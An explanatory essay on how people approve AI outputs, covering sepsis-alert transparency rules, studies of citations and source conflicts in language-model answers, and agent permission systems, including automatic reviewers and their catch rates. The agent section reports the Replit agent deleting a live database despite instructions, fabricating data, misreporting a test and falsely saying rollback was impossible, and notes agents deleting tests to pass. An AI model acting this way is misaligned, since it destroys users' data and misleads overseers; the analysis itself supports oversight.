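For a short time, US rules gave clinicians a right to some of this information. ONC (2024), the federal office that certifies health record software, issued a rule on "decision support interventions". It applied to any tool that learns relationships from training data and then produces a prediction, classification or recommendation. Developers who supplied such a tool in certified software had to provide its "source attributes", a description of how it was designed and tested. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the rule was meant to let users judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

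Nearly all US hospitals have certified software, so the rule applied widely, but it did not cover tools that hospitals had built for themselves. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) told clinicians to ask their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!"

In December 2025, less than two years after publishing the rule, the government proposed to drop the requirement. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked the government to keep the decision-support rules as they were.

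The final rule came out in October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. The office dropped more than half of the removals it had proposed but kept this one. The rule removes all the source attribute requirements and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Hospitals that want the information will have to ask for it in their contracts. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* adds that developers may still have duties under nondiscrimination law and, for some products, under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules.

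The office may well be right that a description of a model does little for a doctor responding to an alert, since she has no time to read it and it would not mention her patient. But a hospital committee choosing a model or setting a threshold does have time. A committee that knew antibiotics were an input to the first Epic model could have suspected the circularity before switching the alerts on. A study of bedside decisions would not detect that benefit.

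Under US law, some decision-support software does not count as a medical device, and so is exempt from FDA review, if it meets several conditions. One is that a clinician can independently review the basis of each recommendation. In January 2026 the FDA issued new guidance on which software is exempt, and LaRocco and colleagues say that autonomous agents come under FDA regulation. The review condition does not create a general right to an explanation, because a company can accept regulation as a device instead. But it comes closer than the source attributes did to what an approver needs, because nobody can review the basis of an alert about one patient without seeing which of that patient's data produced it.

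### The model in general and the patient in the bed

LaRocco and colleagues distinguish between *documentation transparency*, which covers a model's overall performance, and *inferential transparency*, which covers a single prediction. They argue that current regulation addresses almost only the first. The table below shows what each might look like for a sepsis alert. The entries in the right-hand column are invented and belong to different patients.

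| What the clinician wants to know | The model in general | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Could the score reflect a colleague's suspicion? | The first version used antibiotics as an input | Antibiotics ordered at 10:04, score rose at 10:20 |
| Is anything missing? | The second version has no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count | Arrived 35 minutes ago, no blood count yet |
| Is the data current? | The second version recalculates every 15 minutes | Last blood pressure taken four hours ago |
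| Is this an unusual patient? | The hospital adjusted it to its own past adult inpatients | Transferred from abroad with a rare immune disorder |

Even a perfect model card would give the approver only the middle column. She also needs the right-hand column, but its entries mean little without the middle one. For example, a missing blood count looks harmless to someone who doesn't know that the score depends on it. In the third row, a recent score hides the fact that the measurement behind it is old, as the pump's server timestamp did.

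Most of the information in the right-hand column is already in the hospital's record, with times and names attached, so the software could show it without anyone collecting new data. The software could also calculate each score with and without clinicians' orders, and show both. If the full score were 22 and the score without orders were 5, the doctor would know that the full score mostly reflected her own decisions.

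That second score would be more independent of her, but it might not be informative. The comparison model without orders did barely better than chance before treatment began.

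## Answers written by language models: do citations and visible contradictions help readers judge?

Unlike a sepsis alert, which gives the clinician a number without reasons, a language model's answer usually comes with reasons and often with links to web pages. Someone who acts on such an answer is in the approver's position, and the reasons and links help her only if she can use them to tell a right answer from a wrong one. In an experiment with 308 people, links helped a little, but explanations without links made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

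### From ten pages to one sentence

Suppose the pump supervisor asks an assistant how long the pump can run before its bearing needs new grease. Assistants that search mostly use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a search program finds documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Here the search returns ten pages. The manufacturer's 2019 manual gives 4,000 hours, and six suppliers repeat that figure on their pages. A 2024 bulletin cuts it to 2,000 hours because bearings were failing early. The other two pages describe different pumps. The assistant writes "Regrease the bearing every 4,000 hours" and adds three links.

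Such systems often pass only part of each page to the model. In the set-up that Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues tested in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (2025), the model gets each result's address, title, search snippet and publication date, if there is one, plus the 512-token passage (a few hundred words) that best matches the question. For the pump, that passage would be the manual's paragraph on greasing, without any notice on the cover that a bulletin has replaced it. The publication date can also mislead, because a supplier's page from last month may carry a figure from 2019, just as the server timestamp in the pump example was newer than the reading.

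Search snippets can make compatible answers look contradictory because they leave out context. When Cattan and colleagues searched for "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955. In the full articles, the dates referred to different things, such as separate divisions of the company and the release of its first cars.

The model's answer about the pump, "every 4,000 hours", leaves out the conflicting figure of 2,000. The model received the addresses of seven matching pages but no record that six of them had copied the other one. The supervisor therefore sees three links that agree, without the conflicting figure or any sign of the copying.

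### Theta's right and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases. Participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of those, with an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7.

In the main experiment, in August 2024, 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model named Theta. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Theta was right on four of the eight, but participants did not know this and got no feedback. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither, and every participant saw each combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Participants could open the links but could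 not do their own searches.

ChatGPT wrote the explanations. To get explanations for wrong answers, the researchers asked it why those answers were correct. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
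|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with Theta's answers whether they were right or wrong. Without links, participants rated Theta's justifications 5.52 out of 7 when its answers were right and 5.51 when they were wrong, so they could not tell a good explanation from a fluent false one. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, but most of that reduction disappeared when an explanation accompanied the links.

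With links alone, participants accepted 73.4% of right answers and 68.2% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.08. An auditor who finds in a log that a person accepted the answer therefore learns almost nothing about whether it was right. The ratio would probably be higher for easier questions, because participants found many of the wrong answers here more plausible than the right ones.

Whether to show links alone or add an explanation depends on how often the system is right. If readers treated every system as they treated Theta, adding the explanation would give them more right answers overall when the system was right more than about 57% of the time. With a system that was right 90% of the time, readers would be right about 74% of the time with both and 69% with links alone, while someone who accepted every answer would be right 90% of the time. People may well behave differently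 with a better system, but the calculation shows that whatever makes people agree more will score better on a test of overall accuracy. If a wrong answer could wreck a pump or harm a patient, the right-hand column of the table matters more, and links alone did best there.

### Links that most people never opened

Four questions had links, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Overall, people opened a link about a quarter of the time, and no more often when Theta was wrong than when it was right, so sensing an error was evidently not why they clicked.

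When Theta was wrong, 37.0% of people who opened a link reached the right answer, compared with 24.2% of those who had links but didn't open them. Part of this difference may exist because careful people click more. Even after opening a mostly accurate page, 63% still gave the wrong answer. Readers sent to the top of a long page have to find the relevant sentence themselves, and some may have looked only long enough to see that the page was on the right subject.

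The explanation and links also made people less inclined to keep looking, which looks like automation bias. When Theta gave a wrong answer alone, 65.3% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, compared with 25.6% when the wrong answer came with an explanation and links.

### A contradiction in plain sight

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta's answer to whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was yes, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, or roughly half. Participants agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers that had a consistent explanation, about 73% of those with no explanation and 69.7% of those with a contradictory one. Contradictions therefore cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation but reduced agreement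 only slightly below the level with no explanation.

Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random. They occurred in the answers to three particular questions, so part of the difference may come from the questions. No right answer had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether contradictions make people reject right answers. This matters for topics on which experts disagree, because a good answer has to report contradictory claims.

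The researchers suggest software that finds and highlights contradictions. This would help readers who skim, but it can't flag a consistent explanation for a wrong answer, which was the most persuasive kind. Readers might also assume that an answer without highlighting had passed a check.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Another approach is for the answer to show uncertainty, either by marking the uncertain parts or by including phrases such as "I'm not sure". According to Kim and colleagues' review of earlier experiments, only some ways of doing this help people rely on a model appropriately.

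Their own study with 16 people produced a null result. Participants answered three questions, then tried them again with suggested prompts, such as asking ChatGPT how confident it was, asking for sources, or telling it that it was wrong. They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Some said they had become more confident because ChatGPT had repeated its answer, which meant they were counting one source twice. The sample was small, but confidence also rose without a gain in accuracy in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' test.

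### Does the cited page support the sentence?

Theta's links were better than those in many real AI tools. Kim and colleagues cite an audit of popular AI search tools by Liu and colleagues, which found that inaccurate citations and unsupported statements were common. They also cite a case study in which ChatGPT invented medical sources. Both studies appeared before 2025, and the products have changed since, so they are a poor guide to how often these errors occur now.

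Cattan and colleagues found a more favourable result. They told several models to cite a search result after each sentence, then used a language model to judge whether the retrieved pages supported each factual sentence. With an ordinary prompt, the share of supported sentences ranged from 90.5% for Qwen 2.5 to 98.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a Google model was grading some answers written by Google models. Even if 95% of sentences have support, only about 60% of ten-sentence answers would be supported throughout, assuming the failures are unrelated.

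A citation can also be accurate when the page is wrong. One model in the study, asked when the fifth season of *Prison Break* came out, wrote that it premiered on 4 April 2017, citing one page, and that it was released on 30 May 2017, citing another. Each page gave the date attributed to it, but the season ended on 30 May. Both sentences would pass a citation check, and so would the pump answer, because all the linked pages give the figure of 4,000 hours.

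Citations therefore show the reader only the last step of the information's provenance. The model found the number on the supplier's page, but the number originally came from the manual.

### An old page, a real dispute and an error

When pages disagree, a reader needs to know why before deciding what to do. Cattan and colleagues collected 458 questions that were likely to produce disagreement and searched Google for each one, keeping about nine results. Two annotators independently labelled how the results were related, then settled their differences, and a third reviewed the labels. The results did not conflict for 161 questions. For 115, the answers differed but could all be right, usually because the question was vague. Another 115 involved a real dispute, 62 involved outdated pages, and only 5 involved a page that was wrong.

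The researchers set out how a model should respond in each case. An approver probably needs a little more than their rules provide.

| Why the pages differ | Example | Cattan and colleagues' rule | What an approver also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated page | 258 people had visited the International Space Station by May 2022, and 279 by March 2024 | Give the newest figure | The date each figure describes, as well as the page's date |
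| Real dispute | Whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Report the opposing views neutrally | The evidence behind each view, and any that both sides share |
| Error | The *Prison Break* date | Ignore the false page | Which page the system rejected, and why |
| Vague question | The biggest airport, by area or by passengers | Combine the answers | The meaning on which each answer depends |

An approver's needs differ most from an ordinary reader's in the third row. Someone curious about a television series does not want to hear about a bad web page, but a supervisor wants to know that the system rejected the manufacturer's bulletin as an error, because it may have rejected the wrong page.

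Models handled real disputes worst. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its "thinking" mode responded as the rule required in 36.2% of disputes, compared with 74.2% of cases with outdated or false pages, 78.4% of cases without conflict and 83.3% of cases where all the answers could be right. In disputes it typically gave one view, or gave several while strongly favouring one. Where there was a single right answer, it tended to make the opposite mistake and hedge. How confident an answer sounds could therefore mislead readers about whether the question is disputed.

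The model described disputes more fairly when it had to name the type of conflict before writing, which raised its score on disputes from 36.2% to 73.3%. The score rose to 87.9% when the researchers gave it the correct type. Naming the type first slightly lowered its score where there was no conflict, from 78.4% to 74.7%.

Identifying the type of conflict is still difficult. In the 2025 study, the best model was right 65.3% of the time, while a program that always answered "no conflict" would have scored 35%. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, repeated the test on 406 of the questions with newer models. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.0%, compared with 61.3% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its score fell to 66.7% when it had more time to reason. If the choice of display depended on these labels, about three answers in ten would get the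 wrong display.

Khatri and colleagues also tested eleven "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted option instead of writing text. They are much cheaper than Gemini and scored between 50% and 67%. Publication dates had no measurable effect on the models' labels. A system can therefore label a page "outdated" without comparing any dates, so the display should show the dates so that readers can compare them. The order of the pages, which shouldn't matter, affected some models much more than others.

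One version of the test split the task into yes-or-no questions, such as whether all the answers could be correct. Every decision model did worse on this version, and one classified 89 of 102 real disputes as compatible answers. This is about the most harmful mistake for an approver, because it would lead her to think there is no dispute to settle.

The decision models' probabilities were more useful for finding doubtful cases. When the researchers sent the quarter of questions each model was least certain about to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the combined results for eight of the eleven models were statistically level with Gemini's own, at 25% to 37% of the cost. A company could send the same quarter to a person. Only four of the 406 questions involved a false page, and every system did badly on them. Khatri and colleagues therefore ran a further test with a single false source planted among pages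 that agreed. The decision models' labels revealed the false source less reliably than the language model's did, but their probabilities still separated planted sources from clean ones. A display that shows only the most likely label could therefore hide this warning.

### Seven pages against one

A search on an ambiguous question can also return false pages. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, assembled 500 such questions, including when Michael Jordan was born. The basketball player was born in 1963 and a professor with the same name in 1956, so a good answer gives both dates. The researchers added up to two irrelevant documents and up to two false ones to the genuine documents. They made the false ones by replacing the right answer in a real text with a plausible wrong one. A model scored a point only if it gave every right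 answer and no false one.

The best result, 34.4%, came from a method in which separate copies of a language model each read one document, then debated for up to three rounds while another copy summarised the discussion. Giving the same model all the documents at once scored 32.6%. The debate method did much better on existing tests that contained only ambiguous questions (up to 63.0%) or only false documents (up to 57.7%), which suggests that the combination of the two is especially hard. The models date from around 2024, and current ones would probably score higher.

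Two further experiments, with 200 questions each, varied the number of documents supporting each answer. In the first, both answers were right and every document was accurate, but one answer had a single supporting document while the other had up to three. As the imbalance grew, the standard methods' performance fell by up to 8%, because models tended to leave out the answer with less support. In the second, the researchers added up to three documents promoting a false answer, and performance fell by 46%.

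The researchers made all the false documents by the same substitution, so those documents had a common origin. A model that counts documents would still count three against one. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a model could recognise copying, and their set-up gave it no information about which texts shared a source. The debate method protects an answer that appears in only one document by giving each document its own reader. But the six suppliers' pages would also get a reader each, and the bulletin's reader would face seven opposing readers whose answers all came from one manual.

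A better display for the pump would read "7 pages give 4,000 hours, all apparently from the 2019 manual; 1 page gives 2,000 hours, from a 2024 bulletin". Software could detect some copying from shared wording, links or mistakes, but a retyped number leaves few traces, so the display would still need the word "apparently".

### Links from a summary to a court judgment

If readers rarely open links and struggle to find the relevant sentence when they do, a design could take them straight to it. *JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built for people without legal training who have to read Chinese court judgments. The system presents a case as a summary, a timeline, a diagram of the court's reasoning and a table of evidence. Each item has a button that opens the judgment beside it, scrolls to the right paragraph and highlights the text. The surrounding paragraphs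 stay visible, so readers can check whether the summary has taken a sentence out of context.

The evidence table separates what a party submitted from what the court accepted, a distinction many summaries would lose, and gives the court's reason. In one theft case, it shows that the court rejected an official estimate of the goods' value and relied on transfer records and the defendants' statements instead.

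Sixteen people each read one judgment with the system and another as an ordinary PDF, then answered five questions. With the system they took 10.4 minutes on average instead of 14.7, reported less effort, and felt they understood the decision better. Their answers scored 8.8 out of 10 instead of 7.8, but in such a small group that difference could easily be chance (adjusted p = 0.073). The data are consistent with anything from a tiny loss to a gain of more than two points. The system therefore seems to save time, but its effect on comprehension is unknown. Some caution is warranted because people's sense of how well they understood rose more than their scores did.

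The study also could not show whether the links help readers catch mistakes. Before the test, the researchers checked the facts and linked passages by hand, so there should have been few mistakes to catch. A useful next test would plant errors in the summaries and count how many readers found them. Participants also had some complaints. One said that a link could open several passages, which meant having to read them all.

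People later rated how easy the material was to verify, giving the plain PDF 5.5 out of 7, JudgmentLens 4.6, and a PDF combined with the chatbot DeepSeek 3.6, although they always used the DeepSeek combination last and with a different case. The ratings make sense because someone reading the judgment itself has no summary to check.

The question-answering panel shows a rating called "AI Confidence", which describes how well the judgment's text supports the answer. Chen and colleagues explain that the rating is not a probability and does not estimate whether the answer is correct, but most readers would take it for the probability that the answer is correct. "Support found in the judgment" would be a more accurate label.

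### Ranking the sources behind an answer

When an answer draws on several sources, a reader with time to check only one needs to know which matters most. *Visible Reasoning* (Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a panel that ranks the sources by importance. In its main example, an assistant gives a fictional student career advice based on five sources, including his grades, projects and social media activity. The panel gives social media the highest score, 0.74. When the user excludes it and runs the assistant again, the recommendation changes from policy analyst to data scientist.

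The ranking measures how closely a source's text resembles the answer and the model's intermediate steps, not how the answer changes when the source is missing. Resemblance to the answer counts for 40% of the score, average resemblance to the steps for 30%, the share of steps with a clear resemblance for 20%, and directness (how few steps lie between the source and the answer) for 10%. When there are no intermediate steps, resemblance to the answer counts for 80% and directness for 20%. The social media data scored 0.68 on resemblance and 1 on directness, which gives about 0.74 (0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 1).

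Such a score can mislead, as Anbalagan and colleagues acknowledge, because a source may resemble an answer without having influenced it. For example, a news article that argues against buying a share may use much the same words as advice to buy it. The four sources in their investment example scored 0.70, 0.68, 0.67 and 0.66. These scores are too close to support the claim that company accounts, and not news, drove the advice.

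The researchers checked the ranking by removing sources. In each of three invented scenarios, they removed the top source, then the bottom one, and compared the new answers with the original. Removing the top source changed the answer more every time. For career advice, similarity to the original fell to 0.72 without the top source and 0.91 without the bottom one. But ranking the two at random would pass all three comparisons one time in eight. They also describe no second run with every source left in, so some of the change could be ordinary variation between a language model's answers.

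Their user evaluation is just as preliminary. Fifty people, half professionals and half students, tried the panel in guided sessions, then gave a thumbs up or down to a single question, whether the ranking had helped them "understand and trust" the recommendation. Forty-six gave a thumbs up. The researchers had no comparison group and did not measure whether the panel helped people reject bad advice. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made both right and wrong answers more convincing. The researchers who tested the panel all work for Amazon Web Services, which sells the kind of software they used, though they describe the panel as a research prototype and not a product.

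Excluding a source and running the system again still seems the more promising half of the design, because it tests the answer instead of describing it. But the test has to account for copying. If the supervisor excluded only the manual, or only one of the six supplier pages that copy it, the answer would remain 4,000 hours because the other sources contain the same figure. Each source would therefore look unimportant. She would have to exclude the manual and all six copies together, and then the answer would probably change to 2,000 hours.

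## Software agents that ask permission: when the system describes its own work

An *agent* is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, edit files or send messages itself, rather than answer a question and leave the action to the reader. Many agents ask an approver for permission before some of these actions. But the agent often writes both the request and the later account of what happened, usually without even the links that come with a written answer.

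### What a request shows

Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. An example request in Anthropic's documentation shows the description "Run the test suite", followed by the command "npm test". The user can approve the command once, approve it and similar commands from then on, let an automatic reviewer handle approvals, or refuse.

VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* tells users of Microsoft's code editor to review the tool's name and inputs. According to VS Code's *Use tools with agents*, they may have to expand the dialog to see those inputs. OpenAI's agent, Codex, asks before it edits files outside its working folder or uses the network. It can also ask before acting in a connected app, such as an email program. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says these requests depend on how the tool labels its own actions, for example as destructive. A destructive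 action with no label might therefore not trigger a request.

In the "npm test" example, the description is the least reliable part. The command runs whatever the project's settings file lists under "test", and an agent that can edit the project can change that file. A description can also leave out an assumption the agent made. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The description "Cancel your job" would have looked right, but the approver needed to know that the agent had guessed which job to cancel.

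An agent's description of its proposal is not independent evidence for that proposal. If the agent mistakes a live database for a test copy, the same mistake produces both the command and the claim that the command is safe.

Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a language model that approves or blocks an agent's commands, receives only the user's messages and those commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and descriptions because a persuasive justification could sway the reviewer. It also withholds the tools' output. When Anthropic included the explanations and output, the reviewer did worse on a test set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Without them, however, the reviewer cannot determine whether a job number came from a search or the agent made it up. A human approver still sees the agent's description, although explanations made people more likely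 to accept Theta's wrong answers. A request could at least show the command first and label the description as the agent's own.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an agent that builds software from instructions in plain English. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an app when it deleted the app's live database. He had told it eleven times in capital letters not to make changes, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The table compares the agent's output with what people found.

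| Subject | The agent's output | What checking showed |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Records and reports that looked real | Lemkin found fake data and reports, including a 4,000-record database of fictional people |
| Tests | A misleading account of a unit test (a check of one small part of a program) | Lemkin said the agent had been "lying about our unit test" |
| Deletion | An admission that it had deleted the database without permission | Replit's chief executive confirmed that the agent had deleted live data |
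| Recovery | A statement that rollback was impossible and every version was gone | Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked |

The evidence is strongest for the false claim about recovery, because Lemkin tested it. He also had written evidence against the agent's claim in Replit's introductory documentation, which, The Stack points out, said that a rollback reverses database changes. The claim about the test rests on his word. Nothing in The Register's account suggests that the agent invented the fictional people to cover up the deletion.

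Even the usual figures for the damage may come from the agent. SaaStr says the database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reports the same numbers from the agent's message. The headline of Nolan's *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (2025) quotes the agent's apology for a "catastrophic failure on my part". People may find an admission more believable than an excuse, even though the same model produced both.

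Lemkin called the agent's false statement about recovery a lie. A simpler explanation is that the agent presented a guess as fact when it should have said it lacked the information. SaaStr and Replit's chief executive both said the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. SaaStr says the false statement nearly prevented the recovery.

Lemkin's ban on changes was also only an instruction to the model. According to Anthropic's documentation for its own product, instructions affect which actions the model attempts, while the program around it enforces the permission rules. An enforced ban would have denied the agent write access to the live database.

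A permission request might not have saved the data either. The command in the agent's message, "npm run db:push", does not identify the database it will change. Lemkin did not know that the development and live versions of his app shared one database, so he might have approved the command thinking it affected only a test copy. Replit responded by giving each version its own database, and its chief executive promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV.

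### "Tests passed" and a test log

When an agent finishes a change and writes "All tests passed", it may be describing the run that has just finished, an earlier run or no run at all. The reader can't tell which from the message alone, just as operators at Three Mile Island couldn't tell from the valve lamp whether the valve had closed.

A separate test server could run the same tests on a copy of the code and store the results where the agent cannot alter them. Its log might read "version 4c1e, 14:32: 211 passed, 2 failed, 1 skipped; previous version: 230 tests". The approver would see that two tests failed and that there were 16 fewer tests than before. The missing tests matter even if all the others pass, because an agent can remove a failure from the results by deleting the test. The log would not show whether the tests cover the part of the program that matters, or whether they ran on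 invented data.

Some products already keep records apart from the agent's summary. In VS Code, users can expand a past action to see its actual inputs and output. Codex can export a log of each action's result and of each approval, including whether the approval came from the user or from a setting. This export is off by default, so a user who wants the log after an accident may not have one. OpenAI says its security staff use these logs alongside alerts from separate software on the computer. The alerts flag unusual activity, and the logs help explain who requested and approved it.

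### When an approval should lapse

An approval can go out of date too. Before the agent acts on it, someone may edit the file, a supplier may raise the price, or the approver may lose the authority to approve. Security engineers call this a gap between "time of check" and "time of use".

An invented example shows how to close the gap for a file. An office agent wants to email a price list to 300 customers. The mail program, which is separate from the agent, calculates a code called a *hash* from the file's contents, and any edit to the file changes the hash. Real hashes are much longer than the ones below.

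| Time | Event | Hash | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | The agent asks to send the price list | 7f3a | None yet |
| 10:12 | The sales manager reads the list and approves it | 7f3a | Valid for 7f3a only |
| 10:20 | A colleague changes one price from €48 to €84 | b91c | Lapsed |
| 10:30 | The mail program recalculates the hash and stops | b91c | The manager sees the changed price and must decide again |

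With an ordinary approval, the program would have sent a list the manager had never seen. The new price may be correct, but she should have the chance to notice two swapped digits. The program also has to send the exact copy it checked, because the file could change again between the check and the sending. The hash covers only the file, so the approval also needs to be tied to the list of recipients. Correcting a spelling mistake would also cancel the approval, but if the program shows only what changed, the manager can approve again in seconds.

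When prices change by the minute, an approval tied to an exact price would be cancelled too often. A buyer can instead approve a maximum price and a deadline, such as "200 bearings at up to €32 each, until 17:00". Just before acting, the program should check that the approver still has the authority and the agent still has access.

Saved approvals in current products generally depend on the wording of a command. If a Claude Code user approves "npm test" and chooses not to be asked again, the approval usually applies to future sessions in the same project. In VS Code, a saved approval can cover any command that starts with the same words. If someone later changes what "npm test" runs, the old approval still applies. The approval would be safer if it lapsed when the file defining the command changed.

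A system can also treat a user's consent as covering actions the user never considered. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its automatic reviewer detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had already agreed. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes) does not clearly authorise a force-push, which can overwrite history that other people rely on.

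### Why 97% approval proves little

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for individual actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93%. Anthropic thinks the high rate suggests many people approve by reflex, and reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

A high approval rate alone cannot show that users are careless. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user refuses those 10, plus 290 harmless ones that she wants done differently. A careless user refuses 300 at random. Both approve 97% of requests, but the careful user stops every dangerous action and the careless one will probably stop none. The approval rate for plans is also a poor comparison, because people often reject a plan just to have something else built.

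The 97% also leaves out actions that never produced a request. By June 2026, 62% of users had used a mode that skips requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Some of them may be watching the work instead of approving each step. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and 17% of interruptions happened because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

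A better test of attention is to plant dangerous requests and count how many people refuse. Anthropic had an outside company do this with 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Of these, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

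These people were not working on their own projects and had less to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the results to support making its automatic reviewer the default. Still, the drop from 17% to 5% is hard to explain if people were reading every request.

The testers and the reviewer also tended to miss the same commands. The reviewer let 116 through, and the testers caught only 6 of those, or about 5%. If their errors had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16. Adding the testers' refusals to the reviewer's would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

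### Fewer requests

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI reduced approval requests in its own use of Codex. In the paper's illustration, an agent takes 10,000 actions, 9,280 of them inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area that limits what it can reach. The other 720 would have interrupted a person, but a second agent reviews them instead, approving 713 and refusing 7. After four of the refusals, the first agent finds a safer way to continue, so only three requests reach the user.

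A person can open the files and check the target for three requests, but hardly for 720. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises companies with too many routine requests to first adjust the sandbox so that it covers their common safe tasks. Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. The remaining requests could also include more detail, such as which database a command will change, how many records are at risk and whether anyone has tested the backup.

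The risk is that nobody looks at the 713 approved actions. In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, its reviewer caught 90.3% of actions in which an agent had gone too far. At that rate, about five of every 50 such actions would go ahead without anyone seeing a request. That is far better than Anthropic's testers managed, but a careful person might do better. Anthropic says automatic review is "arguably a regression" for anyone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. People who seldom get a request may also lose track of the project, or assume that the agent's actions are safe because they weren't asked to approve them.

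Watching an agent and interrupting it is a reasonable substitute for approval when a person can undo the action, but it comes too late once an email has been sent. The few approval requests that remain should therefore cover actions that nobody can reverse. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible. But Claude classified the actions, so the estimate leaves out any irreversible ones that it wrongly judged reversible.

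## A worked approval screen for a dam operator

Operators cannot return released water to a reservoir, so opening a spillway gate deserves a careful approval request. The dam in this section and all its figures are invented.

It has rained for two days. At 14:00 software recommends opening the gate, which would let water out of the reservoir into the river below. The operator on duty is the approver, and her screen looks like this:

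| Spillway advice, 14:00 | |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Open the gate |
| Confidence | 91% |
| Options | Approve or reject |

The software used much more data than the screen shows. Opening the gate is right only if the water level is above 119.0 metres. Gauge A read 119.6 metres at 13:58, and gauge B read 118.3 metres at 13:56. A third gauge, C, has sent nothing since 11:20. The software also used a rain radar picture from 13:20 and a forecast that starts from gauge A's reading. It assumes that a campsite downstream is empty because a calendar lists it as closed.

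### Rebuilding the screen item by item

The new screen needs an observation time beside each reading. In the pump example, different times could have explained why two readings differed, but they can't here. Even in very heavy rain, this reservoir rises by at most 0.6 metres an hour, or 2 centimetres in two minutes. The gauge readings differ by 1.3 metres, so at least one is wrong. The forecast may show a time of 13:59, but its rain data is 40 minutes old when the operator decides.

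Gauge A and the forecast both point to a high level, but they are not independent, because the forecast derives from gauge A's data. An operator who doesn't know this could count them as two sources against one. W3C's provenance model lets a program record that one piece of data derives from another. If the software stores those links, it can trace the forecast back to gauge A and warn the operator.

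An operator needs more than a traceable source before approving advice. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes a system that draws recommendations from research papers and drops any recommendation it cannot link to at least one claim and one publication. The dam advice would pass a similar test because it can be traced to gauge A.

The operator also can't get a second opinion by running similar software again. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used eight set-ups of the language model GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions from the British parliament by topic. All eight agreed on about three-quarters of the questions, but in 21% of those cases their label differed from the human coders' label. Some of the human labels may be debatable, but the set-ups shared many of their errors.

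The recommendation assumes the campsite is empty. Under ODNI's directive, US intelligence analysts should state an assumption explicitly when an argument depends on it, and explain what follows if it is wrong. The dam screen could read, "Campsite assumed empty from calendar, no check today. If occupied, water reaches the tents 20 minutes after opening."

Gauge C has stopped reporting. Its last reading was 118.2 metres, but the level could have risen by anything from almost nothing to 1.6 metres since then, so either of the other gauges may be right. The reason it stopped also matters, because lightning that disabled one gauge may have damaged another.

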